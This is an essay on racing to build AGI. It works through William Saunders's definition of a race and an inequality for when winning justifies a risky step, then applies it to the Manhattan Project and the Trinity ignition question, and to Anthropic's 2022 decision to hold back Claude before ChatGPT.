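# Racing to build advanced AI: what a race is, and when winning can justify a risky step

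## What counts as a race, and how winning becomes a reason to take risks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic were frontier developers in September 2026, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), and Google competes with both. All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do most of what a human can. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do most economically valuable jobs better than people can. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires systems to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

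Many researchers think this work could end in catastrophe, and some count competition itself among the causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. They used a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush AI systems out for strategic or economic advantage, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity score. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The threshold for catastrophic harm was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of human extinction. With pragmatic safeguards, the panel's estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

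A developer that takes such risks seriously could slow down, but the usual reply is that somebody worse would then get there first. This is a racing argument, the claim that a harmful step is worth taking because it makes a better actor more likely to win than a worse one. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarised an early version of the reply, which she credited to the essayist Scott Alexander: criticism from people who worry about safety will mostly discourage the most careful companies, "and the reckless ones will get there first". Grace thought people had dismissed slowing down too quickly.

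William Saunders made that argument the definition of a race in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an August 2024 essay that also proposes eight principles for people who find themselves in one. Saunders worked on OpenAI's Alignment team and then its Superalignment team, whose job was to prepare for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. According to his forum profile, under the name William_S, he worked there from 2021 until he resigned on 15 February 2024. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would, by itself, make responsible decisions about AGI.

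### High-risk decisions

Saunders begins *Principles for the AGI Race* with high-risk decisions, a broader category than racing. A decision is high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster, up to and including human extinction. His example is the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear bomb. Some scientists on the project had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, but their calculations before the test seemed to rule this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

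He expects AGI companies to face a series of such decisions as their systems improve, each a gamble on whether the newest system has become dangerous. Fifty independent decisions, each with a risk of 1 in 1,000, carry a combined risk of nearly 5%, so a risk limit that looks strict for one decision is loose when applied to each decision in a long series.

A decision is high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that it is dangerous, even if nobody at the company believes that it is. A developer with no competitors could face the same decision about the same model, but a rival adds a reason to go ahead despite the danger.

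### The definition and its inequality

In its short form, Saunders's definition is that you are racing when you act on the ground that "it's better for the world that I win than if someone else wins". The longer form has two characters, Alice and Bob, and a step that Alice might take, Action X. Alice is racing if she takes X because she believes four things:

1. X is bad, counting its consequences for everyone other than Alice.
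2. X makes Alice more likely to win against Bob.
3. The world is better off if Alice wins than if Bob does.
4. The good in that greater chance of winning outweighs the harm of X.

These are beliefs, so Alice is in a race even if she has misjudged Bob completely. As Saunders notes, she can also be in a race while thinking that her own speed doesn't affect anyone else's. If she expects X to make Bob faster or more careless, that effect counts as part of the harm of X.

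The fourth belief is a comparison of quantities, and it can go into symbols that Saunders does not use:

*gain in the chance of winning × difference between winners > harm of X*

The gain is how much taking the step raises Alice's chance of winning. The difference between winners is how much better the world is if she wins than if Bob does. Their product is the expected benefit of the step, and the racing argument succeeds only if this exceeds the harm.

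Suppose that X raises Alice's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe, whoever wins. If catastrophe is 10 points more likely under Bob than under Alice, Alice's better chance of winning reduces the risk by 5% of 10 points, or half a point. That is less than the 1 point X adds, so the argument fails. If catastrophe is 40 points more likely under Bob, the reduction is 2 points and the argument succeeds. The two effects cancel out when the difference is 20 points.

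Two published sets of hypothetical numbers fall on either side of that line. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic, imagines a race between two countries. He supposes a 50% chance of extinction if your side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 60% if the competitor builds it first. A commenter under Saunders's essay supposes an 8% chance of AI takeover from an American project and 50% from a careless Chinese one. The table applies the same Action X to each case, starting with Alice and Bob equally likely to win.

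| Case | Risk if Alice wins | Risk if Bob wins | Overall risk without X | Overall risk with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15.5% |
| Break-even | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Large difference | 10% | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Carlsmith | 50% | 60% | 55% | 55.5% |
| Commenter on Saunders | 8% | 50% | 29% | 27.9% |

X is the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on how much worse Bob would be. That is probably the hardest number for Alice to estimate. She can get some idea of her lead by comparing published models, and some idea of the harm by testing her own. But to judge how much worse Bob would be, she has to forecast how each of them would handle a technology that neither has yet, and she has an obvious motive to think badly of him. Saunders thinks some Western companies would be more responsible than others, but he says the size of the difference is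 uncertain and could change over time.

Besides wanting to avoid catastrophe, each side in Carlsmith's example prefers a world order led by itself. Suppose Alice scores a surviving world at 100 under her own leadership and 50 under Bob's, and extinction at zero. Her victory is then worth 50 on average and Bob's 20, a difference of 30. The 5-point gain in her chance of winning adds 1.5 to the expected score, while an extra point of extinction risk subtracts at most 1. The argument for taking the risk failed on safety alone, but it now succeeds because of a political judgement about Bob, which is even harder to check than a forecast of accidents.

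Alice's victory would be much safer than Bob's only if AGI can be made safe but doing so takes care that Bob would not take. If nobody knows how to make it safe, her victory is nearly as dangerous as his. If making it safe turns out to be easy, Bob will probably manage it too. Alexander (2023), in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, made a related point about companies that care about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He wrote that it would be good for such companies to win, but that the question was academic for the time being because nobody knew how to align AI.

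### Who falls outside the definition, and who slips in

A firm that only wants profit is not racing in Saunders's sense, however fast it moves, because it does not claim that its victory would benefit the world. This is a large exclusion, since the motives in older accounts of the same danger are money and power. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe "unsafe development races" in which two teams hope for wealth or power and take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Saunders's definition also excludes a government that cares only about its own security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate that case from the moral one. A nation may race out of self-interest, but the claim that it morally ought to race depends on its victory being much better for the world.

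An actor that thinks faster AI is good for everybody is also not racing, because it does not regard its own step as harmful and so has nothing to excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out two of the serious arguments for this view: the medical and economic benefits of safe AGI are worth more if they come sooner, and safety research may need more capable systems to study and to use as assistants. A developer persuaded by either argument could make the same release as Alice on the same day without racing.

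Outsiders will therefore often struggle to tell a race from ordinary ambition. Under the definition, a company is racing only if it believes the racing argument and acts on that belief, but a profit-seeking company has a strong incentive to make the argument in public even if it doesn't believe it.

Saunders defines "winning" loosely, as either reaching some fixed goal before Bob or "Alice generally benefiting". The first term of the inequality, the gain in the chance of winning, is a probability only if the goal is fixed. If winning means general benefit, the term becomes something vaguer, such as extra revenue, staff or influence, and almost anything a company does to strengthen itself could count as helping it win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this a race, because they think a race needs a clearly defined goal; as they put it, "there is no GDP race". But the looser meaning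 does cover a real motive, since a developer may think it does good by staying near the front, with a say over rules and norms, whether or not it ever comes first.

### Whether an employee's belief settles the matter

Saunders concludes that your employer is in a race if you work at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or a similar Western company and think that, all else equal, the world would be better off with slower AGI development and more time to understand the technology.

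This conclusion seems hasty. The employee's belief supports the first of the four claims, that the work does harm, but only partly, since a person can want the whole field to slow down and still think that one company's pace makes little difference. The larger problem is that Alice is the company in this case, so whether it is racing depends on why its leaders act. They may believe that speed is good for everyone, or they may simply want the revenue.

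Carlsmith plainly meets Saunders's condition. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and supports restraint by all developers until they understand the technology far better. But he speaks only for himself, so his belief doesn't show what his colleagues believe. His impression is that he worries substantially more about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders.

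Carlsmith does give a better argument for Saunders's conclusion. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will build it anyway. If he is right, a company that understands the risk and has a good reason to continue must have a reason of roughly this kind. But this argument is about what could justify the company's decision, which may not be what motivates it. "Someone else will build it" is also not a racing argument unless it includes the claim that the world is better off if the speaker wins. Carlsmith's example of a bad version, which ends with "I want to be part of the action", does not include that claim.

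His case for Anthropic is different. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, even after counting its contribution to faster and riskier development, because a frontier developer is well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the latest models, set good industry practice and inform regulators. Most of these activities require the company to be near the front, but it doesn't have to be first. Whether this counts as a racing argument depends on how one reads the loose clause about general benefit.

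Statements from the people who make the decisions are better evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. This is a claim that one winner is better than another. But it is about rivalry between countries, and leaves open what either man believes about beating the other.

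The employee's belief may be evidence only of the employee's own reasoning. Someone who thinks AGI is coming too fast and that their own work is part of the problem, but stays because they think their company would be a better winner than its competitors, is personally making a racing argument, whatever the company thinks. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, left instead. NPR reported that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought neither was acting responsibly, so he probably didn't think one would be a much better winner than the other.

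### Other meanings of the word

Most writers on AI use "race" for a situation shared by several parties, not for one party's reasoning. The Alignment Forum's *AI Racing* entry applies the term when companies or governments each have an incentive to advance AI capabilities even though everyone would be better off if none of them did. Game theorists call the standard case a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative payoffs as part of the view they reject. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among companies, which all invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative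 positions stay much the same.

The Alignment Forum's definition of a race doesn't require any party to think it would be the better winner, so it includes the profit-seeking firm that Saunders's definition excludes. But it does require at least two parties with an incentive to advance. Under Saunders's definition, one party that believes it would be the better winner is enough, so Alice can be racing against Bob even if he is barely trying.

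Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, in his example, that extinction risk is only 10% if neither country rushes. If your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because the risk is 50% rather than 60%. If your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and a better position afterwards may well not be worth that. If it isn't, each side does best by matching the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The inequality above assumes that Bob will rush regardless. On these numbers, the case for rushing depends largely on that assumption, and two sides that each expect the other to rush can end up in a race that neither wanted.

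Some developers may not want to slow down, however. Carlsmith notes that an actor who does not believe in the risks will rush no matter what others do and would not sign up to a joint slowdown. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in July 2025 that he rejects the picture of developers who all wish to slow down but feel forced to race. If they are right, there is no race in the Alignment Forum's sense, which requires that everyone would prefer a general halt. Alice may still be racing in Saunders's sense, and her argument is even somewhat stronger if no deal with Bob is possible.

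A second common usage stresses pressure and its effect on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an "AI race" among nations and corporations that "feel they must rapidly build and deploy AIs to secure their positions" and that neglect global risks as a result. Saeri and colleagues gave their expert panel a definition of this kind. Actors under such pressure may hardly notice the harm they do, whereas Saunders's Alice sees the harm and accepts it in order to win. The difference could matter for remedies. A firm that cuts corners under pressure might welcome a rule that binds every competitor equally. Alice, who thinks her side should win, has some reason to resist a rule that holds her back as much as Bob.

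Alexander treats a race as a contest with a lasting prize for coming first, and he argues that most technologies do not offer one. Electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich, but he points out that the balance of power did not change and every developed country ended up with all three. Stealth bombers gave the United States somewhat better planes than its enemies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI would resemble the stealth bomber unless it reached a threshold at which it began improving itself extremely fast, which he doubted in 2023. Readers objected that several of his examples had been races at the time, and in *Open Thread 271* he conceded that any technology with military uses is "more than zero a race".

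His distinction affects how much it matters who wins. If the loser can copy the technology and catch up within a year or two, Bob's victory puts him ahead for only about that long, and a small gain in Alice's chance of preventing this doesn't justify much risk. The difference between winners becomes enormous only if the first AGI gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. But an AI that powerful could also do the most damage if its developer hurried, so anyone who assumes higher stakes to justify Action X is usually assuming greater harm from X as well. Alexander complained of people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety and as a decisive one when discussing China.

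## The Manhattan Project: a race that outlived its reason

Saunders takes most of his lessons from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He imagines that he might have joined it to stop Hitler, and then been horrified by his small share of responsibility for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project closely fits his definition of a race, since some of its scientists dreaded the weapon but worked on it because of who else might build one.

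### The argument for building a bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, had realised in 1933 that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction, but had kept quiet because he saw its military uses. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the secret got out when a French team published the crucial measurement in April 1939. A week later, German officials met secretly to discuss fission and set up a nuclear project in the war office. In August, Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that an atomic bomb might be possible.

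In Saunders's terms, the Allies are Alice, Germany is Bob, and Action X is building a bomb. The scientists feared what the bomb would do. But they thought an Allied project would make a German monopoly less likely, and that a German monopoly would be so much worse than an Allied one that preventing it was worth the harm.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who went to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British delegation, had a narrower reason for building the bomb. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat explained that he had convinced himself the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He wrote that he never envisaged the Allies using theirs, even against Germany. On this reasoning, the Allies needed a bomb by the time Germany had one, but they didn't have to finish first. If Germany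 never had one, they didn't need one at all.

By Ord's account, a badly run committee oversaw the American effort for three years after the letter to Roosevelt, and the United States spent only about $15 million in that time, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three years. British scientists did much to speed up the work by showing that a bomb was feasible, but fear of Germany mattered too. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop fission bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due.

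Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on German work and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. His warning also helped his case for speeding up his own programme. He was right about what the Germans knew, but they judged a bomb harder and riskier to build than the Americans did, and they decided not to prioritise it at about the time the Americans moved from research to production. Wellerstein thinks the fear was reasonable until then, because the two countries had been in similar positions.

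### When the Allies knew there was no German bomb

The race with Germany has no clear end date, because the evidence that it was over built up gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, and they could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most prominent nuclear physicist. They saw no sign of work on the industrial scale that a bomb would require.

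They passed this on to the Manhattan Project, but its director, General Leslie Groves, was not ready to rely on it. He agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but there were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and German scientists had shown an early interest in the problem. Groves wrote that the Allies had to explain these facts away before they could safely disregard the threat.

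Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few of them in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". That June he told some of the same people that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany" early in the work. Wellerstein notes that Stimson was by then using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

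The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents captured at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of the documents as "irrefutable" evidence. But according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time, and Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

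Under the inequality, this weakened the argument for racing, because an Allied bomb could not reduce the chance of a German monopoly by more than the chance itself. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance fell from 50% in mid-1942 to 1% at the end of 1944. The most the project could achieve against Germany would then have fallen fiftyfold, while the bomb remained just as destructive.

Groves could have answered that even a 1% chance of a Nazi monopoly was intolerable. This is a serious reply, since it mattered enormously who won. But it demands proof that intelligence can hardly ever provide, because failing to find a bomb project doesn't prove that there isn't one. Ord notes that some scientists on the project took being "conservative" to mean assuming that nothing dramatic would happen, while others took it to mean assuming the worst. Groves assumed the worst about Germany, and his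 caution about a German bomb committed him to producing another danger.

Even his standard of proof can't account for the last stage of the project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the Trinity test in July, so a German bomb could not have been the reason to continue. The government had already been thinking about other targets. In June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

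### Rotblat's departure and the Szilárd petition

Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, and Wellerstein describes him as the only scientist to leave once Germany was no longer a competitor. His doubts had begun earlier. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt this aim betrayed an ally. He also came to think that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first.

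He still stayed for some months because, as he explained in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. The same worry kept Groves going, but Rotblat gave it up when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

When Rotblat tried to leave, the security officers at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He therefore did not tell his colleagues at the time that the reason he and many of them had for working on the bomb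 was gone.

Rotblat later gave several reasons why other scientists stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity: people wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years, and Wellerstein points to a biography that discusses other possible factors in Rotblat's own departure.

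None of these reasons for staying is a racing argument. The hope of saving lives in the war with Japan was a moral reason to build the bomb, but it did not depend on Japan being close to having one. Groves's remark about the Soviets comes closer to a racing argument, because it puts a new rival in Germany's place. If an actor can replace Bob with a new rival whenever the old one drops out, it may always have a reason to race.

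Szilárd, who had done more than anyone to start the American project, tried to limit how the government used the bomb. About 70 scientists signed his petition of July 1945. They noted that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed, and asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it the chance to accept them before the United States used atomic weapons. Saunders writes that the petition never reached Truman, and that Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

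Einstein, who did not work on the project, came to regret the 1939 letter. Saunders quotes him as saying that if he had known Germany would fail to develop a bomb, "I would have done nothing". But he couldn't have known that in 1939, when Germany had discovered fission and nobody had yet decided against a bomb. Given what the scientists knew then, it seems hard to fault the decision to start. The case for criticism is much stronger from 1944 onwards, when the people running the project continued despite good evidence that its original purpose was gone.

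Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British scientists, gave Soviet intelligence the details of the implosion design used in the plutonium bomb. The race against Germany thus helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner, a consequence that the 1939 argument did not include.

### Could the Trinity test have ignited the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth. He wondered whether it could cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans to fuse in a reaction that spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, took the problem to Compton in person. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's account of the meeting, in which Compton drove Oppenheimer to a lake where they could talk in secret.

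Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. If the atmosphere burned, it would make no difference who had won the race. He refused to let the race justify the risk of extinction, even though that June he had warned of German bombs within a year or so.

The physicist Hans Bethe soon judged the reaction extremely unlikely. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalls that Teller and Oppenheimer were quickly convinced, and that Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in detail at Los Alamos. The surviving report, by Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist, dates from August 1946, a year after the test.

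Their calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy with how fast it loses it. A reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster. Hot nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, which heats the surrounding air. The air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes. Where the physicists were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, and that each reaction would release the largest plausible amount of energy.

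Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio between them, which the report treats as a safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the centre of a fission explosion. The hot region would also have to be large, since fast particles from the most energetic reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop. Heating a sphere of that radius would take the energy from splitting more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if none of that energy were wasted. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. A larger fireball would lose still more energy, because its hot electrons would collide with light and pass energy to it.

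*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the danger fairly definitively refuted, but notes that the physicists left a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

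A reader's correction beneath Saunders's essay disputes his view that the matter was settled beyond reasonable doubt before the test. It cites the report's final sentence and the fact that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test. Their checking is weak evidence that they were seriously worried, since careful people recheck calculations they believe. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Fermi taking bets, hours before the explosion, on whether it would destroy the world, but he was joking. Groves was displeased at first, but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

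Saunders seems to be right about the physics of Trinity. The reservations in the report concern possible gaps in the theory and bombs far larger than the one tested, and the shortfall in energy was immense. But a report from 1946 can't show exactly how strong the case was in July 1945. Teller himself told Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

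Ord raises the different objection that secrecy prevented any outside review and that the people checking the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb. He also doubts that their methods were reliable enough. In 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got about three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A threefold error would not have mattered at Trinity, but this one came from a reaction the scientists had left out, and such an omission could in principle invalidate a calculation with any safety margin. Ord suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis, or that a "red team" could have argued the case against going ahead.

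Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The origin of this figure is unclear, since the 1946 report compares rates of energy and gives no probability of disaster. A limit of three in a million is over 300 times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 that Saunders says would probably have been too high. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, it would still have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths on behalf of people who did not know about the decision.

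### How far the comparison with AI holds

Someone at an AI company could easily reason as Compton did in 1942. He judged his rival's progress by what his own programme knew, and the resulting alarm gave him a reason to do the work he already wanted to do. AI researchers may also stay for the same reasons as Rotblat's colleagues, because they are curious to see whether the next system works, worry about their careers, or leave the question of its use to somebody else.

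But Germany was a single enemy in a total war, and its defeat gave the project an obvious point to stop and reconsider. A frontier developer has several competitors, and none is likely to surrender. If one falls behind, another may take its place, so the argument for racing could remain sound for longer than it did in the 1940s, or merely appear to. The Allies had to infer the state of German work from spies and captured papers. AI companies can compare one another's released models, but these reveal little about what a competitor is developing in private.

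The Manhattan Project was also a government program. Roosevelt or Truman could have ended it with an order, and its laboratories had no customers to lose. Some people now want a government AI project on the same model, but private companies currently do most frontier AI work, and they earn money from the systems they are racing to improve. An AI company that concluded its argument for racing had failed would still have a commercial reason to continue.

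The largest difference is probably the technology. An atomic bomb is a weapon with a known use, and it destroys a city only if somebody decides to drop it, so Rotblat could support building one as a deterrent while opposing its use. AGI would have many peaceful uses, which gives its developers a case for building it that the bomb's makers lacked. But many people who fear AGI think it could cause a disaster nobody intended, perhaps while its developer was still testing it.

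In that respect the ignition problem is a closer parallel than the bombing of Japan, but Konopinski and his colleagues could name the reaction they feared, calculate the energy it needed and compare that with what a bomb could supply. Saunders thinks a theory good enough to estimate risk precisely is probably out of reach for AI, and developers will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour and fail. His willingness to accept the Trinity test therefore gives little support to an AI developer who wants to run a similar risk.

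## Claude and ChatGPT in 2022: racing in the belief that rivals are unaffected

The American bomb project ended up helping the Soviet Union build its own bomb. An AI developer may be confident that its work does not help its competitors in this way, but Saunders would still count the developer as racing if it acts on a racing argument. A confident developer can claim that going faster does not speed up its rivals or that stopping would not slow them, and these two claims are easy to confuse.

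Whether a company's speed makes a rival faster and whether its stopping would slow that rival are separate questions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to respond. If OpenAI had withdrawn the chatbot a month later, Google would probably have kept hurrying, because it had already seen how many people wanted one. OpenAI could have said truthfully that stopping would not slow Google, even though OpenAI's speed had made Google faster. The reverse can also happen. A follower that already copies the leader's work as fast as it can will not speed up if the leader does, but it will run out of things to copy if the leader stops.

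### Counting the effect on rivals separately

The inequality for a racing argument treated all the harm of Action X as one quantity. It can be split in two:

*gain in the chance of winning × difference between winners > direct harm + effect on rivals*

The direct harm is the risk that Alice's own step creates. The effect on rivals is the further risk created if Bob responds by hurrying or taking less care. In the earlier example, X raised Alice's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and added 1 point of risk, so the break-even difference between winners was 20 points. If Bob's reaction adds another point of risk, the break-even difference rises to 40 points.

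Bob's reaction will usually reduce Alice's gain as well. If it cut the gain from 5 points to 2, she would need a difference of 100 points just to break even, meaning that catastrophe would have to be certain if Bob won and impossible if she won.

Setting the effect on rivals to zero therefore helps Alice a great deal. But the direct harm remains in full, and she must still show that Bob would be at least 20 points more dangerous, which is a lot to claim about a company with similar methods and staff.

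The assumption that rivals won't react matters more for some steps than for others. A reckless experiment is dangerous even if no competitor hears about it. A chatbot released in 2022 could do little damage by itself, so most of the harm from releasing one would come from how other companies might respond. If Anthropic had believed that its rivals would not react, it would have had little reason not to release Claude.

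### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company had about 50 people in the summer of 2022, when it finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it and had his staff continue internal safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

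Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives a slightly earlier date, saying that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Anthropic cited this as an example of its caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and added that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it did not regard the systems then available as an imminent concern, which fits a decision made largely out of worry about other developers.

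Amodei has since described the worry more directly. He told Perrigo in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Both are recollections that flatter the company, but the 2023 essay, published when Anthropic was only starting to deploy Claude, is consistent with them.

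Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests that the fear was reasonable. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* relays a New York Times report that management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended the work of numerous groups". Google moved teams onto new AI prototypes and products, targeting a conference expected in May. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that the company also asked its two founders for help. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) notes that Google's executives were still cautious in public about adding AI features.

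Microsoft, already OpenAI's partner, announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023. In February it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine.

A release by one developer clearly changed what another did. But the reports are about products, and a company can rush out a chatbot without training its next model any sooner. The reports also don't establish what would have happened if Anthropic had released its chatbot first. A chatbot from a little-known startup might have attracted less attention, or set off the same rush a few months earlier.

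Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months", which matches the interval Perrigo gives. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result, and Perrigo puts the likely loss in the billions of dollars. Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones.

### After the race had started

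After ChatGPT came out, Amodei concluded that the arms race had begun and that Anthropic could release its model. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. A year later it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

His reasoning assumes that another release adds little once a race is under way. That is plausible for the first Claude, which followed a chatbot that was already famous. It is less plausible for a model that outperforms everyone else's, because a strong model from one company can still make another hurry. In December 2025, three years into the race, OpenAI declared its own code red as Google's Gemini gained ground. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman told staff that the company would release a reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

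Anthropic's case for building such models is that safety research needs them. In its 2023 essay, the company argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could prove it. Anthropic acknowledged "a difficult trade-off" because research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

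In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic named the danger and said it kept some research private because of it. But the essay doesn't estimate how large the effect might be, and without an estimate nobody can tell which side of the trade-off is greater.

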